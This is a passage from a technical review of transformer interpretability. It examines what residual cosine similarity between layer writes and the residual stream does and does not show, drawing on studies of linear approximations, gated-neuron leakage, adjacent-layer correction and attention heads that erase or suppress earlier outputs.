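This does not mean that Llama uses one and a half layers. Suppose the stream starts empty and each layer adds an equal amount of information unrelated to everything before it. The stream after layer $j$ still contains all the writes up to an earlier layer $i$, and the CKA between the two states is $i/j$. Substituting this into the formula gives

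$$D = \frac{L}{1 + \frac{2}{L}\sum_{i<j}\frac{i}{j}} = \frac{L}{1 + \frac{L-1}{2}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

The value is always below 2, and for 32 layers it is 1.94. So even a model in which every layer does entirely new work would have a very low effective depth, because the residual stream carries old writes forward.

Fifteen of the sixteen models fell below this reference, by 21% to 44%. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, also fell below it when Gahtan and colleagues controlled for the first token or for differences in token length. The gap remained after they adjusted the reference for the measured sizes of the writes and for the embedding. When they also included the measured similarity between different layers' writes, the predicted depth dropped below the observed one in all sixteen models. They conclude that the gap mainly reflects correlated writes and is not evidence of unused layers.

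A low ratio of effective depth to number of layers does not show that a model has learned to leave layers idle, because the ratio is similarly low in models with random weights. It is 0.046 for the trained Llama 3.1 8B and 0.035 for an untrained version. Across the nine models compared, training changed the ratio by at most 0.018.

Correlated writes could also help explain why residual cosine similarity rises with depth. Suppose all writes have the same length, every pair has a cosine of $\rho$, and the embedding is negligible. The cosine between the next write and the sum of the $n$ writes before it is

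$$c = \frac{n\rho}{\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}}$$

With $\rho = 0.05$, the cosine is 0.05 after one write, 0.13 after ten and 0.18 after forty. It rises even though every pair of layers is related in the same way. The curve never starts out negative, so this effect cannot explain the whole Llama curve. Because CKA ignores rotations, the correlations that Gahtan and colleagues found need not produce positive cosines between writes.

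Among five Qwen3.5 models, those with a lower effective depth per layer scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a correlation of −0.90, so a lower value does not imply a weaker model. The larger models in this group also tend to have more layers, and the reference value per layer, $2/(L+1)$, falls as layers are added, so the correlation may reflect model size more than how well each layer is used.

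## Mixed writes, overlapping features and averages

A single write can strengthen some of the many features in a residual stream, weaken others and add new ones. The cosine combines all these changes into one number.

To see how, suppose the features are orthonormal: their directions $f_1, \dots, f_n$ all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The stream and the write are then sums, $h = \sum_i x_i f_i$ and $m = \sum_i y_i f_i$, and the cosine is

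$$c = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

Each feature contributes the product $x_i y_i$. This is positive if the write pushes the feature further from zero and negative if the write pushes it back. It is zero if the feature was absent from the stream or the write leaves it alone. (The same dot product can be expanded over the writes of earlier layers, which the next section does.)

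Take a stream $h = (4, 3, 0)$ and a write $m = (-0.6, 0.8, 1)$. The products of their coordinates are −2.4, 2.4 and 0, which sum to 0, so the cosine is 0. Adding the write gives a new stream of (3.4, 3.8, 1). The write has weakened the first feature, strengthened the second until it is the largest, and added a third. Someone who saw only the cosine would report a new feature and miss the other two changes.

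With orthonormal features, a positive cosine guarantees that the write strengthens at least one existing feature, and a negative cosine guarantees that it weakens at least one. The cosine's sign doesn't show which features changed this way, how many did, or whether others changed in the opposite direction.

New content in a write can also make erasure look weaker than it is. For the same stream, the write (−4, 0, 0) removes the first feature completely and has a cosine of −0.80. The write (−4, 0, 9) also removes it completely but adds a large third feature, and its cosine is only −0.32. Csordás and colleagues mention this problem of mixed writes in a footnote.

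The parallel coefficient $\alpha$ handles this case better. It is −16/25 = −0.64 for both writes, because the third feature adds nothing to the dot product. But it is 0 for the mixed write in the first example, so it cannot separate opposing changes either.

The size of the cosine is also a poor guide to how thoroughly a block erases a feature. If a stream contains 100 equally strong features, a write that removes one of them completely has a cosine of −0.1, while a write that weakens all 100 by 1% has a cosine of −1.

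### Features that overlap

Superposition, which Csordás and colleagues also warn about, makes features overlap. The dot product then gains a term for every overlapping pair:

$$m \cdot h = \sum_i x_i y_i + \sum_{i \neq j} x_i\, y_j\, (f_i \cdot f_j)$$

Suppose the stream is $5f_1$ and a block writes a new feature $f_2$, which has a cosine of 0.3 with $f_1$. The residual cosine similarity is then 0.3, although the block has not added any of the first feature. If the cosine between the features were −0.3, the write would look like suppression.

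Whether this overlap affects later blocks depends on how they read the stream, but the cosine is the same either way. A neuron that measures the first feature with a dot product along $f_1$ gets 5 before the write and 5.3 after it, so for that neuron the feature has become slightly stronger. A neuron that reads along $f_1 - 0.3f_2$ gets 4.55 both times.

Small overlaps can add up. If a stream contains 50 equally strong orthogonal features and a new feature overlaps each of them by 0.05, the cosine is about 0.35. If half the overlaps are negative instead, the cosine is 0. A large effect requires overlaps that mostly have the same sign, which is plausible when a block adds a concept related to many already present.

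Orthogonal directions can also represent the same concept. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes neurons that check for one concept along two nearly orthogonal directions. This is possible because two orthogonal vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1). A write orthogonal to the stream may therefore concern a concept that the stream already represents.

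### Orthogonal does not mean new information

An MLP block works on each position separately, so it cannot add information about the text beyond what the stream at that position already determines. It can only add facts stored in its weights or move information to a direction where later blocks can use it. This is true for any value of the cosine.

Even a fixed linear map can produce orthogonal writes. If a block maps every stream $(x_1, x_2)$ to the write $(-0.1x_2,\ 0.1x_1)$, the stream (4, 3) gets the write (−0.3, 0.4). The cosine between stream and write is 0 for every input, although the write is the stream rotated by 90 degrees and scaled by 0.1.

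More generally, any square matrix $A$ splits into a symmetric part $S = (A + A^\top)/2$ and an antisymmetric part $K = (A - A^\top)/2$. For a linear write $m = Ah$, the product $h^\top K h$ is always 0, so

$$m \cdot h = h^\top S h$$

The antisymmetric part always writes at right angles to the stream and affects the cosine only by changing the length of the write.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) fitted such a map to the layers of 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2. The antisymmetric part was 0.675 to 0.687 of the map's size, compared with 0.706 for a random matrix. These appear to be ratios of lengths, since a random matrix divides its squared length about equally between the two parts. In squared terms, the antisymmetric share is about 46%. This share describes the fitted map, not the actual writes, which also depend on where the streams lie. But it suggests that a large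 part of a layer's linear response would count as new features under the cosine.

#### How much of a write is predictable

Several studies from 2026 measure how well the incoming state at a position predicts the write there. Residual cosine similarity is a restricted version of this test that allows only multiples of the incoming state as predictions. A general linear map can also rotate that state and rescale some directions more than others.

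*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that, in a 12-layer model of the same size, a fixed linear map of the incoming state accounts for a median of 74% of a layer's combined write across layers. A map restricted to rotation accounts for 63%. Both figures are square roots of shares of squared length, so the maps account for about 55% and 40% of the squared length. The calculation does not subtract the average write, so a vector that the layer adds at every position can also count as predictable.

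Oskin also replaced one layer's output with the map's prediction at the position being tested. The model still produced the same next token in a median of 92% of cases. Much of what a layer writes is therefore a routine transformation of its input, at least in this small model.

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* fits a separate map for each token, using 64 other tokens with similar streams, and treats the part of the update that the map doesn't predict as the remainder. The full updates align almost perfectly with the predicted ones, but close alignment is easier to achieve this way than with one map for all tokens, because a map fitted to so few neighbours is very flexible.

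When the predicted state replaced the real one, larger prediction errors tended to produce larger changes in the model's output. The rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Some correlation is expected, because a larger error disturbs the model more. The prediction error also can't be attributed to a single mechanism, since it may come from attention to other tokens or from a nonlinear computation on the token itself, and a more flexible map would reduce it.

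*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) fits the best linear map, plus a constant, from each MLP block's input to its output. In three 12-layer models, the share of output variance explained by this fit ranged from about 0.2 to above 0.99, with no consistent trend across depth. In GPT-2 it was 0.996 in layer 2 and 0.22 in layer 8, counting from 0. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function, but the variance explained varies across their layers in quite different ways, so the architecture does not determine which blocks are nearly linear.

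A high share can also come from very few directions. In layer 2 of GPT-2, a map that uses a single direction fits almost as well as the full map, and the share explained for the median output coordinate is only 0.16. Raw cosines have the same problem with dominant coordinates.

Whipp then replaced individual MLP blocks with their linear maps. The table shows the share of variance explained and the rise in perplexity for some of these blocks.

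| Model and layer | Variance explained | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, layer 1 | 0.47 | 19 |

In llama-160m, the replacement that fits better does four times as much damage, so the few percent of a write that a linear map misses can be essential.

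*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) reports similar replacements in larger models. In GPT-2 Large, replacing any one of the 36 MLP blocks raised perplexity by no more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase was below 4% for each of layers 7 to 15, but 513% for layer 0. A linear map can therefore replace many middle MLP blocks with little increase in perplexity, but a few blocks need their nonlinearity. The cosine does not distinguish between these two kinds of block, because a linear map can produce a write at any angle to the stream.

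### Cancellation inside a block

A block's write is itself a sum. In an attention block the terms come from heads, and in an MLP block they come from neurons. If the terms are $m_1, m_2, \dots$ and $c_k$ is the cosine of term $k$ with the incoming stream, then

$$c = \sum_k \frac{\lVert m_k \rVert}{\lVert m \rVert}\, c_k$$

The weights add up to more than 1 whenever the terms partly cancel, so this is not an ordinary average. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* notes that an attention block sums its heads' contributions before writing to the stream, so two heads can cancel each other completely.

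 That 2025 study therefore measures each head's output before the block combines them.

For example, let the stream be $h = (10, 0)$, and let one head write (3, 1) and another (−3, 1). Their cosines with the stream are 0.95 and −0.95, but their sum, the block's write, is (0, 2), which has a cosine of 0. Conversely, heads that write (1, 10) and (1, −10) each have a cosine of only 0.1, but their sum is (2, 0), which has a cosine of 1.

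In both cases the block's cosine correctly describes what reaches the stream. But it does not follow that nothing in the first block opposes the stream, or that the second block consists of heads that amplify it.

Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* suggests that cancellation is common in individual predictions. It calculates how much each neuron and attention channel adds to the logit of the predicted token. In the main model, the contributions against that token were 20 times as large as the net total, and the median across 18 models was 7 times. These figures combine all layers, so they do not show how much cancellation happens inside one block.

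A per-neuron measurement can show this. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, split a block's write into one vector per neuron and project each vector onto the direction of the whole write. The result is a signed number that shows whether the neuron supports or opposes what its own block writes. Projecting onto the incoming stream instead would split residual cosine similarity in the same way. If neuron $k$ has activation $s_k$ and output vector $d_k$, then

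$$\lVert m \rVert\, c = \sum_k s_k\, \frac{d_k \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Summing the positive and negative terms separately shows how much amplification and suppression the block's cosine hides. The same calculation works for attention heads and needs no extra model runs.

### What an average over tokens hides

An average cosine of 0 can mean that every write is orthogonal to its stream, or that half of the writes have a cosine of 0.4 and the other half −0.4. An average of −0.05 can come from a cosine of −0.05 at every token, or from −0.5 at one token in ten and 0 at the rest. The second case might be a specialized mechanism, which a curve of averages would not show.

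Balogh's experiments show how much a block's behavior can vary between occurrences of the same word. In one layer of GPT-2 Medium, 221 tokens seemed to need the full MLP block, because replacing it with a linear map raised the average prediction error by more than a set threshold. Of the 149 that also appeared in a second set of Wikipedia articles, only 47 still exceeded the threshold, and for 40 the linear map gave better predictions than the block did. The correlation between the two sets was 0.04. This suggests that grouping tokens by word would not be enough to separate different kinds of write, although the experiment did not measure cosines.

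Plotting the full distribution of cosines at each layer, or at least several percentiles, would reveal such cases. Reporting the share of tokens above and below the shuffled baseline also helps. Wang and colleagues keep both the mean and the variance of each neuron's contribution, and give a low score to neurons whose contributions change sign between tokens. Low variance helps identify neurons that behave consistently, but a neuron that matters only in rare contexts would also score poorly.

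### Following individual features

None of these distributions shows which features changed. The most direct tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, where each direction is a candidate feature. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders trained on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream to trace where a feature comes from.

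To study a single write, an analyst can encode both $h$ and $h + m$ with the same autoencoder and subtract the first set of feature values from the second. With an ideal autoencoder, the differences for the first example in this section would be −0.6, 0.8 and 1, which the cosine of 0 does not show.

Real autoencoders reconstruct the stream only approximately, and one trained on states after a layer may fit the states before it less well. Each feature also has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that the encoder direction determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the stream. The two can differ, so a write along one feature's decoder direction may also change the measured values of other features.

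### Input and output weights of single neurons

Gerstner and Schütze study amplification and suppression without running the model on any text. They compare the direction that an MLP neuron reads with the direction that it writes. Their 12 models, which include Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, have gated MLP blocks, in which each neuron has two input vectors and one output vector. If $z$ is the normalized stream, the neuron writes

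$$\phi(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot z)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot z)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

where $\phi$ is a smooth activation function. Neurons with a cosine above 0.5 between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ are "enrichment" neurons, because they typically add more of what they detect. Neurons with a cosine below −0.5 are "depletion" neurons. A further distinction depends on whether the gate vector also lies along the output direction.

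In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. Most of these are enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last ones.

This is largely the opposite of the activation-based pattern. In Llama 3.1 70B and in the MLP blocks of Qwen models, activation-based measurements show a negative stretch followed by positive values in the later layers. Only the early positive stretch in Llama agrees with the neuron weights. Differences between the models studied are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement, because both kinds of study include Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models.

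The two measurements can disagree because they compare different things. The weight cosine concerns one direction at a time and counts every neuron equally, however rarely it is active. Residual cosine similarity compares the sum of all the active neurons' writes with the whole stream. An enrichment neuron also rarely writes exactly what it reads. It may detect Ireland and write something closer to Dublin, which adds a related concept as well as strengthening the one already there.

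#### Gates that reverse a neuron's effect

Another possible reason is that the gate can change the sign of a neuron's write. The activation functions in these models, SiLU and GELU, are slightly negative for negative inputs. Suppose a neuron has $w_{\text{out}} = w_{\text{in}}$ and normalization only divides the stream by a number $s$. Its contribution to the dot product with the stream is then

$$\phi(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot z)\, \frac{(w_{\text{in}} \cdot h)^2}{s}$$

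The square cannot be negative, so the sign depends only on the gate. The neuron strengthens what it reads when the gate is open and weakens it when the gate is closed. A depletion neuron does the reverse. Gerstner and Schütze found a depletion neuron in OLMo-7B that reinforces the word "again" when it is already a weak candidate for the next token.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, measured how much this matters in ten gated models. Between 62% and 83% of the gates were closed at a typical token, and between 53% and 91% of the neurons in the middle layers were of the strengthening kind. (They count any neuron whose input and output vectors align positively after adjusting for the normalization's learned scale, which is a looser criterion than a cosine above 0.5.)

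A closed gate passes only a small value. With SiLU, a gate input of −1 gives −0.27, while an input of 2 gives 1.76, so it takes about seven such closed neurons to outweigh one open neuron. When 83% of gates are closed, there are only about five closed neurons for every open one. In this illustration, the closed neurons can therefore determine the sign only if the open ones partly cancel each other.

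Dam and Gopalakrishnan found this kind of cancellation in seven of the ten models. Open strengthening neurons expanded the directions they read, open weakening neurons contracted them, and the two effects offset each other, leaving the contraction from closed gates. On average, an MLP block wrote against a direction in its input by 15% to 46% of that direction's size, although it amplified between a fifth and a third of individual directions.

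This shows how a layer full of enrichment neurons can still oppose much of what it reads. But it does not establish the sign of the residual cosine similarity, because the measurement covers only directions at right angles to the incoming stream. The measurement also covers only the middle layers, so it does not show whether closed gates make depletion neurons reinforce the stream near the end of the model.

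To test directly whether closed gates explain the disagreement, one could apply the per-neuron formula from earlier in this section and group the terms by whether the gate is open and whether the neuron's weights are strengthening or weakening. If closed gates are the explanation, strengthening neurons with closed gates should account for most of the negative total in the layers where the MLP cosine is negative. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

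## Which earlier writes a block opposes or reinforces

The residual stream entering a block is the sum of the embedding and every earlier block's write, and the block's own write can oppose one of these vectors while reinforcing another. Splitting residual cosine similarity into one term per earlier vector shows which vectors make it positive or negative.

### The cosine as a sum over earlier writes

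Let $w_l = a_l + m_l$ be the combined write of layer $l$. Its incoming stream is $h_l = h_0 + w_0 + \dots + w_{l-1}$, so the whole-layer cosine is

$$c_l = \frac{\lVert h_0 \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}\cos(w_l, h_0) + \sum_{i<l} \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}\cos(w_l, w_i)$$

Each term is the cosine between the new write and one earlier vector, multiplied by that vector's length relative to the current stream. If the preceding layer's write is 0.3 times as long as the stream and has a cosine of −0.2 with the new write, it contributes 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.06. For a single MLP block, the sum has one more term, for the attention write of the same layer.

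The terms can cancel. Suppose the embedding is (5, 0) and two layers write (0, 3) and (3, 1), so the stream is (8, 4). If a third layer writes (1, −2), the cosine between its write and the stream is 0, which is the sum of 0.25 for the embedding, −0.30 for the first write and 0.05 for the second. Residual cosine similarity therefore doesn't show that the third layer strongly opposes the first layer's write (their cosine is −0.89).

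If the earlier vectors are orthogonal to each other, the squares of the weights, rather than the weights themselves, add up to 1, so each of 25 equally long vectors has a weight of 0.2. Deep in a network, even a strongly negative cosine with one earlier write therefore changes the total only a little.

### Cosines between layers' writes

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues measured the cosines in this sum in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, the source of the shuffled baseline described earlier. They recorded every layer's combined write on about 100,000 WikiText tokens, computed the cosine between each pair of layers' writes at each token, and averaged over tokens to get a matrix with one row and one column per layer.

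They report that the writes of neighbouring layers have an average cosine of about −0.2, with some pairs reaching −0.4, in five of the seven model families they studied (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). Layers further apart write at right angles to each other or in similar directions. The partial reversal of one layer's write by the next, called adjacent-layer correction, is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. They did not find it in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models.

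Training produces the effect. In OLMo 7B, the matrix shows no consistent correction 5% of the way through pretraining. Negative values appear in the middle layers by 21%, then become more negative and spread to more layers.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan later ran the released code on Llama 3.1 8B and got a smaller average. Over the layers where the effect is concentrated, the mean was −0.133 for the base model and −0.123 for the instruction-tuned version. The strongest pair, layers 11 and 12, averaged −0.23 in the base model and −0.21 in the tuned one. Over all pairs of neighbouring layers, the mean was about −0.03.

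They also measured other models on a common set of texts. The table gives averages over neighbouring layers between roughly one-eighth and five-eighths of each model's depth. For the adjusted values, they removed the five largest coordinates and subtracted each layer's average write.

| Model | Raw cosine | Adjusted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.17 | −0.18 |
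| OLMo-1B | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-2B | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.08 | −0.05 |
| GPT-2 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Phi is a doubtful exception because its layers share a component that is the same at every token, and this component makes the raw cosine positive. In Gemma-2B, a single coordinate hides most of the effect. GPT-2's cosine is positive with or without the shared component.

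The average was also positive in two mixture-of-experts models, whose MLP blocks send each token to a few of many small networks. It was 0.06 in OLMoE-1B-7B and 0.34 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where all 23 neighbouring pairs showed reinforcement. Correction between neighbours is common in the models Patrawala and colleagues chose, but it is not a general property of trained transformers.

Reinforcement is stronger still when a model uses the same layers twice. *SMELT* (2026) reports that in a looped mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 billion parameters, writes from two visits to the same layer had an average cosine of 0.56, compared with 0.16 for visits to different layers. If the first visit's write is 0.2 times as long as the stream at the second visit, it adds about 0.11 to the second visit's residual cosine similarity.

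### Attention and MLP writes

Patrawala and colleagues repeated the measurement separately for attention and MLP blocks. Attention writes reinforce those of other attention blocks and oppose the MLP writes of earlier layers. MLP writes oppose the preceding MLP write and the attention writes from their own layer and the layer before. The researchers conclude that MLP blocks do most of the correcting, but attention blocks also do some.

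This fits the curves for Qwen3, where attention cosines with the stream are positive throughout and MLP cosines are negative in the middle layers. Opposition within a layer affects the MLP curve in particular, because the MLP block's incoming stream already includes that layer's attention write.

### Does the next layer respond to the write?

The writes of two layers can have a negative cosine even if the later layer does not respond to the earlier one. For example, the next layer may add a fixed vector that opposes the preceding layer's average write. The shuffled baseline detects this static alignment, but it cannot show whether changing the first write would change the second.

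To test whether a layer's output depends on the preceding write, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied that write by a factor between 0 and 2 in the layer's input. They then measured the cosine between the original write and the layer's new output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine became more negative almost linearly as the factor rose, whereas a layer that wrote a fixed vector would give the same cosine at every factor. When they removed the preceding write entirely, the cosine turned positive, most strongly in early layers. At much larger factors, the opposition began to weaken.

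So the next layer responds to what the preceding layer wrote. But a layer that shrinks every direction in its input would pass the same test, so the result does not show that the layer distinguishes the preceding write from the rest of its input or evaluates its content.

To split the response into parts, Dam and Gopalakrishnan ran the next MLP block twice, with and without the preceding write in its input, and each time measured how much it wrote in the direction of that write. The table gives averages as fractions of the preceding write's length, after the same adjustments as above. The net value is the sum of the first two columns minus the third.

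| Model | Attention | MLP without the preceding write | Reduction when it is present | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.34 | −0.19 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

In all four models, the MLP block would write along the preceding layer's direction if that layer's write were missing, and it writes less in that direction when the write is present. GPT-2 has this response too, but its layers still reinforce each other because attention and the rest of the MLP output contribute more in the same direction.

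As OLMo-1B trained from 2 billion to 3 trillion tokens, the reduction grew from almost nothing to 0.30, while the amount the MLP block would have written anyway stayed between 0.12 and 0.18.

### Which directions the next layer reverses

Patrawala and colleagues used the next layer's Jacobian to test whether that layer shrinks the whole preceding write evenly. The Jacobian is a matrix $J$ such that adding a small vector $v$ to the layer's input changes its output by about $Jv$. As with the linear maps in the previous section, only the symmetric part, $\bar{J}$, determines whether this change points along $v$ or against it.

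Each eigenvector of $\bar{J}$ is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the layer responds to an addition along that direction. If the eigenvalue is −1, the layer writes an equal amount in the opposite direction, which cancels the addition. If it is 0, the layer does not respond along that direction, and if it is 0.5, the layer adds half as much again.

The researchers took 50 cases (a token and a layer) in which the layer opposed the preceding write. For each, they selected the 50 eigenvectors that carried most of that write. The eigenvalues formed two groups, one near −1 and the other near 0.5, so the layer almost exactly reversed the write along some directions and reinforced it along others. In 50 cases without opposition, the eigenvalues clustered around 0. The researchers concluded that correction is selective. However, the selected directions held only a little over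 15% of the preceding write's squared length, so the two groups do not describe the whole write.

The original analysis had no other vector for comparison. Dam and Gopalakrishnan repeated it on the same model and text and passed two more vectors through each Jacobian: the preceding layer's write at a different token, and a random direction. The last column gives the change in the layer's output along each direction, per unit added.

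| Direction | Eigenvalues below −0.75 | Eigenvalues above 0.25 | Overall response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding write at the same token | 37% | 29% | −0.34 |
| Preceding layer's write at another token | 41% | 16% | −0.35 |
| Random direction | 18% | 8% | −0.31 |

The two groups of eigenvalues also appear for the other token's write, although that write was not part of this token's computation. The overall response is nearly the same for all three directions. The two real writes differ most clearly in the share of reinforced directions, which is 29% for the token's own write and 16% for the other token's. If the layer responds differently to its own token's write, it seems to reinforce more of it.

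In the cases that lacked opposition, the response was about −0.13 for all three directions. Choosing tokens with a negative cosine therefore selects tokens where the layer shrinks its input strongly in general, which explains the contrast with those cases.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan also found that, in ten models with gated MLP blocks, the MLP block two layers after a write reduced its own writing along that write 90% to 95% as much as the next layer's MLP block did. The average cosine between writes two layers apart is still close to zero, partly because the layer in between has already removed some of the earlier write and partly because attention tends to write along it. Opposition can therefore be concentrated in neighbouring layers without a mechanism that targets the preceding layer.

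### Rejected proposals or general shrinking

Patrawala and colleagues hypothesize that one layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, after gathering more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. The researchers did not test this hypothesis.

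Their indirect evidence is that correction varies with the token. They counted the neighbouring pairs with a cosine below −0.1 for each token in text generated by Llama 3.1 8B. Newlines averaged 12.4 such pairs and the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning often depends on the surrounding text, tended to have high counts. The count also rose by about one for every thousand tokens of preceding text.

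In the list of high-count tokens, "Jul", "Today" and "user" each occur exactly 100 times in 100 documents. They almost certainly come from the fixed header that Llama's chat format places before each conversation, so each token's 100 occurrences amount to one observation.

The competing explanation is that the leak from closed gates, described in the previous section, makes gated MLP blocks write against most of what they read. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this explanation by continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on 249 million tokens while gradually removing the negative side of the gate's activation function. The adjusted cosine between neighbouring layers rose from −0.18 to 0.02. In a control with the same training but an unchanged activation function, it ended at −0.17. In Llama-3.2-1B, it rose from −0.22 to 0.15, while the control ended at −0.18.

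The altered models predicted text worse than their controls, so they had not fully adapted to the change. The result is still good evidence that closed gates cause the correction in these two models. The average cosine between neighbours is therefore a poor guide to which features a model rejects. A model could still reject individual features within the general shrinking, but detecting this would require following identified features from one layer to the next.

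### Could this explain the negative half of the curve?

Adjacent-layer correction might explain the negative cosines with the stream in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B. Nobody seems to have tested this, so the explanation below is inferred from separate measurements, mostly on smaller models.

Correction between neighbours is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which roughly matches the first half, where Csordás and colleagues found larger relative norms. A larger relative norm gives the preceding write more weight in the sum. With a cosine of −0.2, a preceding write contributes −0.06 if it is 0.3 times as long as the stream, and −0.02 if it is 0.1 times as long. A drop in relative norms near the middle would therefore weaken the negative term at the depth where the curve turns positive.

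The older writes could easily outweigh this term. With the cosine of −0.13 measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a preceding write of relative length 0.3 contributes about −0.04. Fifteen older writes, each with a weight of 0.15 and a cosine of 0.02, would contribute +0.045 and make the total slightly positive. This may be why Llama's curve is mostly positive in the early layers, or correction may not have started there.

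The test uses only the recorded vectors, subtracting the preceding write's term from each layer's cosine and averaging what remains. If the negative stretch disappears, the preceding write accounts for it; otherwise, the opposition is to the embedding or to older writes. The subtraction should be done token by token, because multiplying an average weight by an average cosine gives the wrong contribution when the two vary together. In GPT-2, which offers a second check, neighbouring layers reinforce each other, so any negative stretch in its curve would need a different cause.

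### Documented cases of erasure

Two studies of individual attention heads give more specific evidence of erasure. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) followed one head's output through a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream. They were testing a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that some components erase earlier writes to free space in the stream.

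To track how much of the head's output $u$ remained in the stream $h$, they used the ratio

$$\frac{h \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

This ratio is the parallel coefficient formula applied to a stream and one earlier write. It rose to about 1 when the first-layer head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. It fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block, where six of the eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to that output, together removing about 91% of it in the median case.

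They then removed the first head's output from the values that those six heads read, without changing the rest of the stream. The ratio stayed at 0.91 after the third layer's attention block, so most of the erasure depended on the heads reading that output. In this model, attention heads erase the output, and they do so after it has been available to other blocks for a full layer. The correction between neighbouring layers in larger models differs in both respects.

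Such a case could barely affect residual cosine similarity. If the head's output is 0.1 times as long as the stream and the erasing block's total write is 0.3 times as long as the stream, removing 91% of the head's output contributes only −0.91 × 0.01/0.3, or about −0.03, to the cosine.

Erasure can also make the results of other methods misleading. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component raises each token's logit by multiplying the component's output by the model's output matrix. For the sentence "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it indicates that the early head raises the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". When Janiak and colleagues gave that head unrelated text as input, this apparent contribution stayed the same, so the head was not using the sentence to predict "bottom". Later heads cancel much of the apparent contribution. The result suggests that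 a large part of the erased output is nearly constant across texts, in which case erasing it removes little information.

The other case depends much more on content. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one attention head in the 11th of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a repeat of "love". The head attends to the earlier "love" and writes against that prediction, which makes other words such as "war" more likely.

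The mechanism is visible in the head's weights. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token's own logit among the ten most reduced. Deleting everything the head does except copy suppression preserved 77% of its direct effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text.

This head opposes a particular prediction, whichever earlier layers wrote it, and only when the predicted word already appears in the text. GPT-2's neighbouring layers still have positive average cosines, so a well-documented suppressor can be invisible in the average matrix. Suppression near the end of other models may be invisible for the same reason. Lad and colleagues propose a final stage that suppresses irrelevant features, yet Llama's late writes mostly point along the stream.

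Copy suppression also complicates experiments that remove earlier components. In a task where GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the right name, McDougall and colleagues disabled three heads that copy the name into the prediction. Later heads partly compensated, and 39% of this compensation came from two suppressing heads that now had less to suppress. Deleting an early write therefore changes the later writes that would have opposed it, so the drop in performance understates what the deleted write contributed.

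## Whether alignment predicts a block's effect

A block's effect is the change in later computations or in the prediction when its write is removed or altered. Residual cosine similarity is measured in an unaltered run, so only an intervention can show whether it predicts this effect. Researchers have skipped whole layers, removed only the parallel or only the orthogonal part of each write, and trained models that never add the parallel part.

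### Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B

After measuring the cosines in Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues ran the model on ten GSM8K problems, skipping one layer at a time. They compared the combined write $w_l$ of each later layer with its write $\bar{w}_l$ in the run with the skipped layer, using the relative change

$$\frac{\lVert w_l - \bar{w}_l \rVert}{\lVert w_l \rVert}$$

They also measured how far the next-token probabilities moved.

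Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what later layers wrote, but it changed the current prediction about as much as skipping a layer in the first half. The cosines are mostly negative for much of the first half and mostly positive in the second, so the change of sign does not mean that layers matter less to the current prediction.

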